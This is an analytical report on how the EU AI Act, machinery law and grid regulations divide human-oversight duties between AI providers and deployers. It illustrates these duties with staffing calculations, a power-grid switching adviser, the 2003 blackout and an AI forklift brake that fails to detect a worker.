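Eurostat defines an IT specialist as someone who has "the ability to develop, operate and maintain ICT systems" and for whom this is the main part of the job. A controller who has run a gas network for twenty years does not count, even if they know exactly when the shut-off system goes wrong. The number of IT specialists at a company is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it has good overseers in its control room.

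Process knowledge may be scarce as well. Eurofound found that trouble recruiting professionals and machine operators was especially widespread among small and medium-sized firms, mainly because too few people applied. For a factory, a shortage of operators is a more basic problem than a shortage of data scientists. The OECD estimates that fewer than 1% of workers will need advanced AI skills such as programming or model development, while many more will need to use and interpret data. A controller responding to a leak warning needs these more common data skills.

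Eurostat also puts its question about expertise only to firms that do not use AI, whereas the duty to assign an overseer falls on firms that do. The figures on AI use cover every purpose, not just high-risk ones. Among manufacturers that used AI in 2024, 27.1% applied it to marketing and sales and 26.2% to production, according to Inzonex, and only some of the production systems would be high-risk. The Commission reports that AI use rose by 48% in 2025, but this growth is hard to interpret because, as the AI Council at BCCI points out, Eurostat widened its definition that year from seven technologies to eight.

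A survey by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, comes closest to measuring the skills overseers need. Interviewers questioned 5,342 employees in eleven EU countries between February and May 2024 (Cedefop, *Artificial Intelligence in EU Workplaces*, 2024). Only 15% had taken part in any training on AI tools in the past year, and 44% thought their employer was unlikely to provide it. The survey also asked employees how well they could interpret the results of AI applications and understand their limitations (Pouliakas and Becuwe, *AI and the EU skilling challenge*, 2024). Cedefop concluded that more than half of employees had low AI competency.

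These are self-ratings, and people often do not notice when their own oversight fails. The questions are also about AI in general, so an employee who understands machine learning may score well without ever having seen the gas company's system. Another may score badly but know from experience that the system's readings are unreliable after a cold night.

### How many people does oversight take?

The number of overseers a firm needs depends mainly on how many hours a year the system runs under supervision. A control room that is never empty has to be staffed for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. If an employee works about 1,650 hours a year, then:

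8,760 / 1,650 ≈ 5.3

Staffing one post around the clock takes more than five full-time employees. If the supplier's instructions require two controllers at all times, the company needs more than ten. If 240 recommendations arrive in an eight-hour shift and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks take 40 hours. Five controllers would have to work at the same time, and the company would need about 27 employees to fill their posts all year.

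Suppose the company's personnel department uses high-risk software four hours a week to sort job applications. That is 208 hours a year, or about an eighth of one employee's time. The department should train at least two people so that one can cover when the other is on holiday, but it does not need to hire anyone.

Article 26 places the same duty on a firm with 49 employees as on one with 250, but 5.3 people are 11% of the smaller firm's workforce and about 2% of the larger firm's.

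These numbers overstate the extra cost for a company that already staffs its control room day and night. If it has six controllers and each spends 40 hours a year on the supplier's course and simulator practice, the company loses 240 working hours, about 15% of one full-time post. It may need more staff if checking the system's output takes up much of a shift, but it would be adding to a post that already exists.

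A small distributor might staff its control room for only 50 hours a week and leave a technician on call at other times. If the supplier's instructions require somebody to watch the system whenever it runs, the distributor needs 3.7 more employees to cover the other 6,160 hours a year. It could switch the system off at night instead, but then it would lose the protection when nobody is watching the pressure. The burden is therefore heaviest for firms that wanted AI to let them run their equipment unattended.

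### What employers say compliance costs

The cost figures that employers quote are for a different burden. In March 2026, nearly fifty business associations signed the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter to EU lawmakers organised by DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's trade association. The letter gives two cost estimates for a small or medium-sized firm that develops a high-risk AI system.

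The lower estimate is up to €319,000 in initial costs, which the letter takes from the European Commission's original impact assessment for the AI Act. The letter puts costs in each later year at up to €150,000. The higher estimate is €600,000 in initial costs and comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, an industry body, and the General Catalyst Institute. It includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. According to the letter, costs on this scale would cut a smaller firm's profits by 30–40%.

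Both estimates are for providers. A gas company that buys a system would pay some of these costs through the price, shared with the supplier's other customers. A third of the higher estimate, €600,000, is for outside certification, which the supplier of the shut-off system would not normally need, because Article 43 of the Act lets the provider of an infrastructure system under Annex III carry out the conformity assessment itself.

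A deployer can't work out what its overseers will cost from either estimate. If an employee costs €60,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a round-the-clock post costs about €318,000 a year. That is almost exactly the Commission's upper estimate for a provider's initial costs, but the deployer would pay it every year. A company that only has to train its existing controllers would pay a small fraction of this. Nobody can give a meaningful average cost for human oversight without knowing which of these situations deployers are in.

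### Should the law require firms to train their staff?

Employers have directed most of their criticism at the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. In *AI at work* (2026), BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, asked lawmakers to delete it. BDA argued that firms already train their employees out of self-interest and under existing obligations, that national law and agreements with trade unions cover the subject, and that a vague duty creates legal uncertainty. It accepted that the Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers would remain.

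FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, took a similar position in *Rebuilding Europe's Digital Competitiveness through smarter regulation* (2026). It wanted AI training to be voluntary except for people who oversee high-risk systems. It also asked the EU to set a common minimum level of skills for essential sectors such as finance and healthcare. In *AI in the workplace* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE opposed any new law on AI at work and asked for training money from the EU budget. The employers' groups therefore raise little objection to requiring competent overseers, but they dispute who else a firm must train and who should pay for it.

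BDA's claim that firms train their staff anyway is partly true. According to the OECD, more than half of workers who use AI report that their employer paid for training. Cedefop's figure of 15% is lower partly because it includes employees who never use AI at work. But even by the OECD's figure, many AI users are untrained, and the smaller firms in its generative AI survey did worse.

Trade unions generally favour a binding duty, and these gaps support their case. An employee cannot easily insist on training that the employer is free to refuse, and a firm that saves money on training may not be the one harmed by the resulting mistakes. Pouliakas and Becuwe report that AI training is more common in organisations where staff have representation, as one would expect if unions and works councils press for it. However, large firms are more likely to have both a works council and a training budget,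 so the association does not show that representation causes more training.

The two sides are closer on training itself than on whether the law should require it. The European Economic and Social Committee advises the EU institutions and has members from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. *Shaping Europe's Competitiveness with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from its Employers' Group alone, calls for lower compliance costs but also for governments to prioritise retraining, in cooperation with schools, universities, unions and employers. Lawmakers compromised in June 2026, voting to weaken Article 4 without deleting it.

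The weaker duty may still affect oversight indirectly, because a firm that has taught its operators nothing about AI will have more to teach those it must later appoint as overseers.

### How firms can close the gap

Most firms with experienced operators would probably do best to train them. These operators already know the process, which takes years to learn, and there is much less to learn about how one AI system behaves. The training could follow the literacy framework from interface, in which everyone in the organisation, including contractors, learns what AI is, which systems the firm uses and whom to tell about a problem. People who work with a system also learn its limits, how it fails, how to check its output and when to call for help. Overseers would then need to practise stopping the system safely.

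Training takes people away from their work, which is hardest for small firms. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 smaller firms, though not a representative sample, and found that time constraints, maintenance costs and skills gaps were among the main obstacles to using digital tools well. Authority is easier to provide, because the gas company can write into a controller's job description that they may switch the system off without asking.

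Hiring is slower and less certain. A small distributor that advertises for an AI specialist competes with banks, software companies and employers abroad. In Eurostat's survey, 41.9% of employers said that applicants for IT posts wanted too much money. The new employee would also have to learn the gas network before overseeing anything alone. Hiring makes more sense for the engineer who studies the logs, because one engineer can support every shift.

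#### Sharing overseers

Several small firms could jointly employ overseers. If six gas distributors share one round-the-clock post, each pays for about 0.9 of an employee instead of 5.3. But a controller who needs ten minutes for each check can do only 48 in an eight-hour shift, or eight for each distributor. On a very cold night, all six systems might raise alarms at once.

The companies would benefit from buying the same AI system, because an overseer trained on one supplier's system may not understand another's. Misheva notes that certificates tied to one vendor's products make the labour market less flexible. FEDIL wants EU countries to recognise one another's AI training certificates, which could help firms share staff across borders. A general certificate would still not show that its holder knows a particular network.

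Sharing an overseer between distributors makes it harder to meet the legal requirement that the overseer have authority. The overseer may work for one distributor and have to cut off gas to another's customers. Each company would have to give the overseer that power in a contract and make sure its own managers respect it. The companies would also have to agree in advance whose alarm the overseer handles first and who pays for an unnecessary shutdown.

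#### Buying oversight as a service

A firm could also pay an outside company to watch its system remotely. This spreads the cost over even more customers and gives a small firm access to specialists it could not hire. The AI Act may permit this, but the gas company would remain the deployer, with its own duty to make sure the overseers are competent.

The greatest difficulty with outsourcing oversight is giving the overseers authority to intervene. If an overseer from a service company wrongly shuts off gas to thousands of homes, the gas company will want compensation. The service company can protect itself by agreeing only to send warnings and leaving each decision to the gas company. But the gas company then still needs someone on duty at all hours with the competence and authority to act on the warnings.

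A service contract could give the outside overseer the power to act and limit liability for mistakes made in good faith, but the gas company would then have to trust outsiders with its network. If the vendor that sells the oversight service also supplies the AI system, it has a commercial reason to play down the system's errors, so someone at the gas company should at least review the pattern of the overseer's decisions.

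#### Doing without the high-risk system

A firm that cannot find overseers can decide not to use a high-risk system. It then has no duties under Article 26 and does not have to give anyone the authority to oversee such a system. It might still use AI to forecast demand and buy gas, as long as a failed forecast would not endanger anyone.

For a small distributor with very few staff, this may be the responsible choice, but it is not always the safest one. The shut-off system is meant to prevent accidents, and without it the distributor would go back to ordinary valves that close at a fixed pressure. The AI Act requires no overseer for those valves, but they cannot predict a dangerous build-up before it reaches the limit.

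## How does the division work in critical infrastructure?

The operator of a power grid or waterworks usually knows its equipment better than any AI provider does. The AI Act nevertheless lets the provider specify the oversight measures for high-risk systems. In this sector, it can be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave out oil, hydrogen, the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, and systems used solely for cybersecurity. AI in trains or aircraft may still be high-risk under product safety law.

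The Commission also reads point 2 as covering only operators that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The gas company's shut-off system would then be high-risk only if its government had identified the company as critical, which might not happen to a small distributor with few customers. This reading would exempt many of the firms least able to find overseers, although their customers are just as exposed to accidents. A court might reject it, because the definition of critical infrastructure that the Act borrows from the directive concerns assets and networks necessary for an essential service and does not mention whether their owner has been identified as critical.

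A supplier may not know which of its customers are critical, because operators can keep that status confidential. The Commission says suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and critical operators can demand compliance in their tender documents without explaining why.

Three examples show how the two grounds in the 2026 definition of a safety component, a protective purpose and dangerous failure, apply to infrastructure:

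- An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network qualifies by its purpose, which is to detect dangerous pressure.
- An AI system that adjusts traffic lights might be sold as a way to shorten queues, but a failure could send two streams of cars into each other. The Commission counts it as high-risk. It does not count software that only analyses traffic flow.
- A forecast of electricity demand does not qualify if separate equipment keeps the grid safe, because a wrong forecast would then mainly cost money.

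Other cases are less clear, partly because the Commission's draft is narrower than the law. The draft covers an infrastructure component only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. The definition that the European Parliament and Council adopted two months later also covers components whose failure would be dangerous. The difference could matter for a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in such a system could affect grid stability, but excludes it because it sees no direct link to harm.

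Providers should also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. If the gas company keeps its old fixed-limit valves working behind the AI system, that would count against high-risk status. Yet the Commission lists a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes the system as an extra safeguard not needed to manage the bridge.

The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page still calls them a draft. Even a final version would not settle these questions, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

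### An AI adviser in an electricity control room

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. Suppose two parallel lines carry 400 megawatts (MW) each from a windy coast to a city, and each can safely carry 600 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry 800 MW, or 133% of its limit, and may fail too. An AI system detects this risk and recommends reconnecting the lines inside a substation so that 250 MW takes another route. The two lines then carry 550 MW in total, so if one fails, the other can carry the full load at 92% of its limit.

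Following the recommendation costs almost nothing, whereas the usual alternative is to pay power stations to change their output. But if the system overestimates how much power the other route can carry, the switching moves the overload somewhere else.

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which ran the evening before the day being planned. It took about an hour to compare ways of configuring nine substations and produced about 20 to 30 plans, each covering the whole day, from which operators chose. An experimental design in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) works on the live grid. It uses an AI agent originally trained to act alone, but an operator must confirm each action before it takes effect.

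#### Is the adviser high-risk?

In its electricity examples, the Commission includes under Annex III a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but excludes one that warns the control room of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads. It excludes the second partly because that system "does not act on itself" and only gives the operator more options. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III.

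One way to reconcile the examples is to ask how much the grid's safety depends on the system. The rules would then cover a tool that operators rely on to keep the grid stable, but not a warning that is one of several safeguards. An adviser could therefore come under the rules as operators grow to trust it, even if its software stays the same. Classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, so a cautious provider of a switching adviser would treat it as high-risk from the start. The rest of this case assumes that the adviser is high-risk.

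### The five abilities in the control room

For each ability listed in Article 14(4), the provider can supply part of what the control room needs, and the rest depends on knowledge that only the grid operator has.

#### Understanding and monitoring the system

The provider knows what it left out of the system. The first version of GridOptions considered only changes inside substations, and screened them with a simplified calculation before running the full calculation on a shortlist. An operator who knows this will understand that "no strategy found" still leaves the option of changing the output of power stations.

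The provider can also test how the system handles disruptions such as cyberattacks and equipment failures. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, simulates both and has drawn up a test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to its official progress report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

The provider cannot learn from such tests that a particular breaker has been sticking since the last frost, or that a repair crew is working on a line the model shows as available. TenneT's developers leave the final choice to the operator, who may have information that the tool lacked when it ran.

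#### Staying aware of automation bias

GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) says that this reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. It also proposes "mirroring", in which the AI system shows operators patterns in their own decisions. For example, an operator might learn that she accepts the top option far more often at the end of a night shift.

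The idea is sensible, but the published test of GridOptions did not examine whether it works. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) took all eight senior operators who used the tool through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four of them without any difficulty, and the average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools averaged 69. The researchers point out that the test included no case in which the AI gave poor advice, so it shows that operators can use the tool but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

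The grid operator could find out by planting bad strategies in a simulator. It also knows things about its shifts that no supplier can see, such as which teams are short-staffed and who feels able to contradict the software.

#### Interpreting the output

GridOptions shows the highest line loading for each period of the day and marks values above the warning thresholds in yellow and red. It draws the substations in the style of the control room's existing software. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, an early-stage open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET, adds explanations and estimates of uncertainty to its recommendations.

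Two of the eight TenneT operators needed help only with the substation drawings, which show exactly what to switch. A provider can use this finding to see where to improve the screen or the training. In a follow-up, three operators sometimes skipped the drawings because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping them saves time when the strategy is familiar, but an operator could miss a mistake in a strategy that only looks familiar.

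The meaning of a number also depends on local conditions. If the software uses a fixed limit, a line loading of 98% may be acceptable on a cold, windy night, when the air cools the line, but alarming on a hot, still afternoon.

#### Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output

An operator can disregard advice by not following it. That is safe only if doing nothing is safe, so the provider should show what would happen on the grid if the operator took no action. GridOptions does this by displaying a default strategy alongside its own proposals.

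Reversing an action that staff have already carried out is harder. In the example with two lines, demand in the city may have risen by 100 MW since the switching. If the operator returned to the old arrangement and one line failed, the other would now have to carry 900 MW instead of 800 MW. The operator therefore needs a new calculation before undoing the switching. The provider can build that calculation into the system and have the system check whether an action can be reversed before recommending it.

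The grid operator has to know whether anyone can reverse an action in time. GridOptions marks equipment that the control room cannot switch remotely. If a technician needs 40 minutes to reach the substation, the operator may have to reject an action that looks excellent on the screen. The same applies if the neighbouring grid's control room has planned its evening operations around the new flows.

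#### Stopping the system in a safe state

A factory can often stop a machine, but a grid operator cannot shut down the grid, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals need power, and restarting a dead grid is slow and dangerous. However, Article 14(4)(e) requires the AI system, not the grid, to come to a halt in a safe state.

An AI system that advises operators could halt safely by ceasing to issue recommendations, showing clearly that it has stopped, and leaving every switch in its current position. The conventional tools that measure flows and check the N-1 rule must keep running when it stops. If they take their data from the same server as the AI system, operators could lose both when that server is shut down or fails.

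Stopping the AI system partway through a sequence can also be dangerous. If the grid operator stops it after the second of five switching steps, the grid may be weaker than it was before the first step or would be after the fifth. The provider should design sequences so that the grid meets the N-1 rule after every step, or state which steps the system should not be stopped after. The grid operator must have staff who can take over by conventional means from the point where the system stopped, which is harder if they have lost practice while using it.

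A halt can also be safe at first and become unsafe later. For example, a grid arrangement chosen for midday solar power may overload a line by evening. The provider can warn about this in the instructions for use, but only the control room staff can judge how many hours they have before the halt becomes unsafe.

### When the grid operator builds its own tool

If TenneT's GridOptions tool is high-risk, TenneT would be both its provider and its deployer, with the duties of both. It developed the tool for its own control room with the French software firm Artelys and Delft University of Technology, under a programme for tools that it could not buy. TenneT's operators helped design the screens, so the designers learned directly from the deployer.

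The version in use today may be exempt because it is an existing system, but a significant redesign would end the exemption. The researchers who tested the tool expect that it might eventually work with operators more as a team-mate than as an adviser.

Few infrastructure operators have the engineers to do what TenneT did. Open-source components such as those of AINETUS lower the cost, but an operator that assembles them into its own high-risk system becomes a provider and needs people who can meet the design requirements. An operator can avoid becoming a provider by buying a finished product. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid. VDE (2026) reports that it runs entirely on the operator's own computers, so no data leaves the company. This improves security, but a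 supplier that receives no data depends on the control room to report problems with the system.

VDE also mentions that many grid operators are short of experienced staff, the people most likely to notice when such an assistant's analysis is wrong.

### Certified grid operators

EU law already regulates the skill of some of the people who would oversee such a system. The rules are in Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, known as the system operation guideline, which is binding despite its name. It applies to transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, and its Articles 58 to 63 deal with training and certification. They are much more specific than Article 26 of the AI Act:

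| | System operation guideline | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the skill | Staff in charge of running the transmission grid in real time | Anyone assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system |
| What they learn | A list of subjects, including grid equipment, emergencies, restoring power and handling stress | "Necessary" competence and training |
| How they learn it | On the job under an experienced colleague, and in a simulated control room | Not specified |
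| How the firm proves it | A formal assessment by written or oral exam, practical test, or a combination | Not specified |
| How long it lasts | At most five years, with the possibility of extension | Not specified |
| Without it | Nobody may work unsupervised in the control room | The deployer may not assign the person |

The guideline shows that lawmakers can regulate the competence of overseers in some detail without requiring a university degree. Each company sets the level of competence and certifies its own staff, but it must keep the results, and the energy regulator can ask to see the exam records. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority would first have to decide what evidence to ask for.

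The difference is partly justified, because the guideline covers one profession in a few dozen companies, whereas Article 26 covers recruiters, doctors and grid operators, and no single exam could suit all of them.

A certificate under the guideline is strong evidence that a person knows the grid, but it does not prove that they can oversee an AI system, because the guideline does not mention AI. However, the training must cover the systems that staff use on the job, so a grid operator that introduces a switching adviser can use that training to teach staff about it. The operator could add a simulator exercise in which some of the adviser's recommendations are wrong, and make the result part of the certificate. The provider could supply the exercises, and the operator could adapt them to its own network.

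The certification duty applies only to electricity transmission companies, not to companies that distribute electricity to homes or supply gas, water or heat, though national law may impose its own rules. Transmission companies are large and already have simulators and trainers. EU law is therefore most specific about overseers' skill where firms can most easily provide it, while it requires a small gas distributor only to use overseers with the "necessary" skill.

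### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its final report of April 2004, a joint task force of the US and Canadian governments traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the control room of the company FirstEnergy. The software there was conventional, not AI, but the operators were overseers who depended on a machine to alert them to problems.

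The alarm software failed at 14:14, but the operators could not see this on their screens. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and failed, and the operators received no alarm for any of them. Computer support staff knew that servers had crashed and restarted them at 15:08, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators did not begin to realise that their system was not working until about 15:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarm software failed. At 16:05 another important line failed, and the collapse spread across the region within minutes.

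According to the task force, FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout from spreading by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05. This is the nearest thing a grid has to an emergency stop, and it would have left many people without power to keep it on for the rest. Operators could have done this, but they would have needed to know that the grid was in danger.

Gaube and colleagues write that people can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. The operators in Ohio had the control, but their alarm system had broken, and their screens looked the same as they would have if the grid were quiet. Training them to read alarms better would not have helped, because no alarms came.

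Skill still mattered, because other companies and grid controllers telephoned with reports that did not match the screens, and better-trained operators might have doubted the screens sooner. The task force recommended stronger training and certification. But the operators were also unlucky that the regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, had problems with its own monitoring. An employee there had switched off the automatic running of an analysis tool to fix a fault and forgotten to switch it back on.

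An AI adviser could fail in the same way. If its data stopped updating at 14:14, it might keep reporting that no action was necessary, and control room staff could wrongly conclude that the grid was fine. The provider can guard against this by showing the age of the data and sending a regular signal whose absence triggers a separate alarm. The grid operator can run that alarm on a different server from the adviser and require staff to investigate whenever a telephone call contradicts the screen.

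### Two allocations outside the AI Act

American authorities have divided the work differently. In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. It recommends that developers test their models for failures, biases and dangerous capabilities. It also recommends that owners and operators secure their systems, be open about how they use AI, monitor its performance and share the results with developers.

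The framework is broader than the AI Act in that it gives a role to the companies whose computers run the AI. If a cloud failure stops an AI system that advises a grid operator, the system's developer and the control room may both be unable to fix it. But the framework does not require the developer to specify oversight measures that the operator must carry out.

The framework now has little institutional support. An advisory board of company executives, researchers and officials helped write it. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, so the board no longer exists. The framework was never binding, but companies can still use it as a checklist.

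In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies mainly address infrastructure owners and operators, and advise them to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it for the task, test it, keep people involved in important decisions and make sure the equipment can fail safely. They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

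This guidance is not binding either, but it does not depend on one government's advisory board. A change in US policy would not by itself end the other six countries' support, so the guidance will probably last longer than the 2024 framework.

The AI Act starts with the provider, and the joint guidance nearly reverses that order. The agencies want the operator to decide what it needs and then demand it from the supplier, including information about any AI in the products it buys. This suits a company like TenneT, which knows what to ask for and whose business suppliers want to keep. A town waterworks with one engineer may not know which questions to ask, and a supplier that refuses to answer risks losing only a small order.

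## How does the division work in manufacturing?

Machinery safety law now mostly determines how providers and deployers divide oversight in factories and warehouses. Until July 2026, AI systems that keep machines safe were due to come under the AI Act's oversight rules. The Digital Omnibus changed this, leaving the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, to govern them.

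### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by Section A. Similar requirements apply to makers of Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only through the product's own law. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

Under the amended Article 2(2), little of the AI Act still applies to a high-risk AI system in a machine. The classification rule in Article 6(1) remains, along with a rule on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions. Article 14, on designing for oversight, and Article 26, on assigning competent overseers, do not apply. Read literally, Article 2(2) excludes even the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which lawmakers probably did not intend. Under that reading, a warehouse would have to help its staff understand a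 chatbot that drafts letters, but not an AI system that brakes forklifts.

The Commission must fill the gap with a delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law under powers the lawmakers have given the Commission. The act will add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. The Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period to four months. No draft was public by early December 2026.

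Everything on that list is a duty of the provider. The list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers, so the Commission has no instruction to impose an equivalent duty on factory owners. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation would also be an odd place for a staffing rule, because it concerns how manufacturers design and build machines.

The move does not in itself leave machinery unregulated for longer than other products. The high-risk rules will not apply to products in Section A until August 2028 either. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. In the meantime, these safety laws apply:

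| Period | Machine maker | Factory or warehouse owner |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive | National law based on the Work Equipment Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The same |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation with the new AI requirements | The same |

Factory owners keep their AI Act duties for other systems. For example, software that evaluates workers' performance is an employment use under Annex III of the Act, so Article 26 will generally apply to it from December 2027.

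### The older division of labour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and reduce them in a fixed order. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards through design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks. It must then add protective measures against the risks it could not eliminate. Finally, it must tell users what risks remain and whether they need particular training or protective equipment.

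Suppose a company makes a machine that cuts cardboard. It might shape the housing so that no hand can reach the blade. If workers have to reach in to clear jams, the company can fit a guard that cuts the power when somebody opens it. It can then use the instructions to warn users that the blade is still sharp when the power is off and tell them to wear gloves. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker taping down the guard's switch to save time. Where applicable, it must let users test the safety functions and supply any special equipment the tests require.

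The employer's duties come from the Work Equipment Directive (2009/104/EC), which EU countries have written into national law. The employer must choose equipment that suits the workplace, maintain it, and give workers adequate information and training. If safety depends on how the equipment is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use. Only workers with appropriate training may drive vehicles such as forklifts, and the employer must set traffic rules and take measures to keep people on foot out of the vehicles' way.

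The division in manufacturing resembles the AI Act's, except that the employer depends less on the manufacturer's instructions. Under the Work Equipment Directive, the employer must assess the dangers of its own workplace even if the manual does not mention them.

### When nobody can list the errors

The older division works for the cardboard cutter because its maker knows how the guard can fail. The maker can test for a worn switch or a broken wire and tell the employer how often to check. An AI system that detects people may fail because of a combination of conditions nobody thought to test, such as a kneeling worker in a reflective vest beside a pallet wrapped in shiny film.

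A manual or training course that warns "the system may fail to detect people" is accurate, but does not help the employer work out where this is likely to happen. Maintenance also involves more than replacing worn parts, because a detection system can become less reliable when, for instance, the warehouse installs new lighting or gives its staff different uniforms.

Testing reduces the uncertainty, but it takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a system detects the person in all of *n* independent trials, the highest miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

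3 / *n*

A maker needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that its system misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials.

Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000, and people step in front of a warehouse's ten forklifts 20 times a day in total. The system will miss someone about every 50 days, but each driver will experience a miss only about every 500 working days, or less than once in two years. Drivers cannot learn from their own experience what the system tends to miss. Someone who collects all their reports might learn it over time.

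The Machinery Regulation already deals with part of this problem. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee from how the behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and the machine must, where relevant, show operators what it is about to do and why. For all machines, the maker must minimise operators' stress and fatigue, partly by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A maker therefore cannot easily justify a weak detection system by saying that the driver will watch constantly.

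#### What counts as self-evolving?

Makers usually train a model and then freeze it, so it no longer changes in use. It is unclear whether such a model counts as "self-evolving". *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (Intertek, 2025) says it probably does, because the model evolved during training and the results appear during operation. It describes this approach as based on a system's capabilities. Intertek, a testing company, would gain business from a broad reading, since more makers would need outside testing.

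Four industry associations said in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that the meaning was uncertain and that different interpretations could affect how firms design their machines. Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), writing for the German industry federation BDI, asked lawmakers to make adaptivity an essential characteristic of AI, to distinguish AI from static software. Depending on the wording, this change could exclude many frozen models from the AI Act altogether.

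Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving matters because the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, to assess self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires third-party assessment. If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, and no other entry on the regulation's list covers it, it needs no outside assessment and will also fall outside the AI requirements due in 2028.

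### The forklift that misses a person

In August 2026, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described a hypothetical case in Social Europe. An experienced driver has recently learned to use a forklift with an AI system that detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The system does not recognise the person and gives no warning, so the driver has to brake metres before impact. Afterwards, the driver and the safety representative have no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

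This brake would almost certainly be a safety component. The European Commission gives the similar example of a vision system that detects a person near a robot and stops or slows it to prevent injury.

#### What the maker could have done

The maker should have known that people step out from behind boxes in any warehouse, even though it could not have known how this one stacks them. It should have tested the system with people who were partly hidden, crouching or carrying something. It could then have put the results in the instructions, including the situations in which the system did worst.

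The designers could also have made the system less dependent on recognising people. A laser scanner that triggers the brakes for any obstacle does not need to tell a person from a box, although it may cause more unnecessary stops. The forklift could slow down automatically wherever its view is blocked.

A warning is harder to provide than the ETUC example suggests. Software can report a dirty lens or a lost signal, but if it has classified a person as part of the boxes, it detects no error to report. A second sensor with a conflicting reading could at least trigger an alarm.

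#### What the warehouse operator could have done

The operator knows where the blind corners are and when people walk through the aisles. It could place a dummy behind a stack of boxes and drive towards it 20 times, with a safe way to stop if the system fails. If the system misses one person in five in that situation, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If it misses only one in 1,000, the chance is about 2%. The operator can therefore find serious weaknesses specific to its site, but it cannot prove the brake is reliable. A safety officer could run this test without knowing how to build an AI model, particularly if the maker supplied the dummy and the procedure.

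The operator can also lower the speed limit. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and the loaded forklift then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The stopping distance is about 4.7 metres at 10 km/h and about 2.4 metres at 6 km/h. If a colleague steps out three metres ahead and the AI fails, the driver can stop in time only at the lower speed.

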